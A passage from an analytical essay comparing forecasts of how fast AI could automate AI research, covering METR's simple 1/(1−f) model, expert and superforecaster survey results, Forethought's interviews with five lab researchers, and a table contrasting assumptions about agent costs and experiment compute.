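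A simpler calculation lands between these forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) took about 15 hours to build and write up. It treats labor and compute as inputs with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and assumes that research tasks can't replace one another. If agents do a share f of the tasks, labor speeds up by:

1 / (1 − f)

This is the limit reached in the million-dollar budget example when agents cost nothing, and it is 100-fold at 99% automation. The formula works only when agents are much faster than people at the tasks they take over, so the agents' cost has almost no effect on the result. The model also assumes that people always do some of the work.

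### What experts expected

In METR's 2025 forecasting pilot, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, was 8%. Both figures look low now that METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic extends to threefold, although one company's pace isn't the same as the whole field's.

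For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about the bottlenecks in March 2024. It asked each to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced every employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the company got extra compute to run the copies, so they took none away from experiments.

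The table converts their answers into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Over 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Over 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

Multiplying labor by 900 would make research 30 times as fast if labor and experiments had equal weights and an elasticity of 1. Four of the five expected a far smaller speedup. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the extra labor wouldn't speed up.

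Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Their estimates of the gain from allocating resources better ranged from 5% to 100-fold. They also doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones. One gave the example of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

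Five people from the interviewers' own networks are a small and biased sample, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress. They also answered before agents could do much research. But they had run experiments at leading companies, and their answers are some of the only evidence from such people about very large increases in labor.

### How much the cost of agents explains

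The forecasts make different assumptions about agents and experiments, and they also measure different things.

| Forecast | Cost of agents | Compute for experiments | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric framework, 2023 | Below human cost | Grows with investment | 3 years from 20% to all cognitive tasks |
| Simulation on fixed chips, 2025 | Falls as software improves | Fixed | 60% chance of over 3 years of progress in less than one |
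| AI Futures Project | A fixed share of compute | A separate fixed share | 1.5 years from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| Compute slowdown, 2025 | Not included | Slower growth also slows algorithms | Month-long tasks 7 years later than trend |
| Researcher interviews, 2024 | Free | Grows at the usual rate | 2 to 20 times as fast |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the forecasts' different start and end points. Davidson's 3 years begin when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, while the AI Futures Project starts counting only after AI has taken over all of a company's coding, so both forecasts could be correct.

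The starting price of an agent can't explain much of the rest. If agents cost ten times as much as these forecasts assume, prices falling at Denain's estimated rates would close the gap in 12 to 17 months. A delay of that length would be a serious error in a forecast for 2027, but it's small compared with the seven-year delay from slower growth in compute.

How fast the price of agents falls matters more, especially with a fixed number of chips. But cheaper agents help only if they have enough experiments to learn from or can choose better ones. The compute-slowdown forecast assumes that nothing can make up for a shortage of experiments, while the AI Futures Project assumes that better research taste can partly make up for it.
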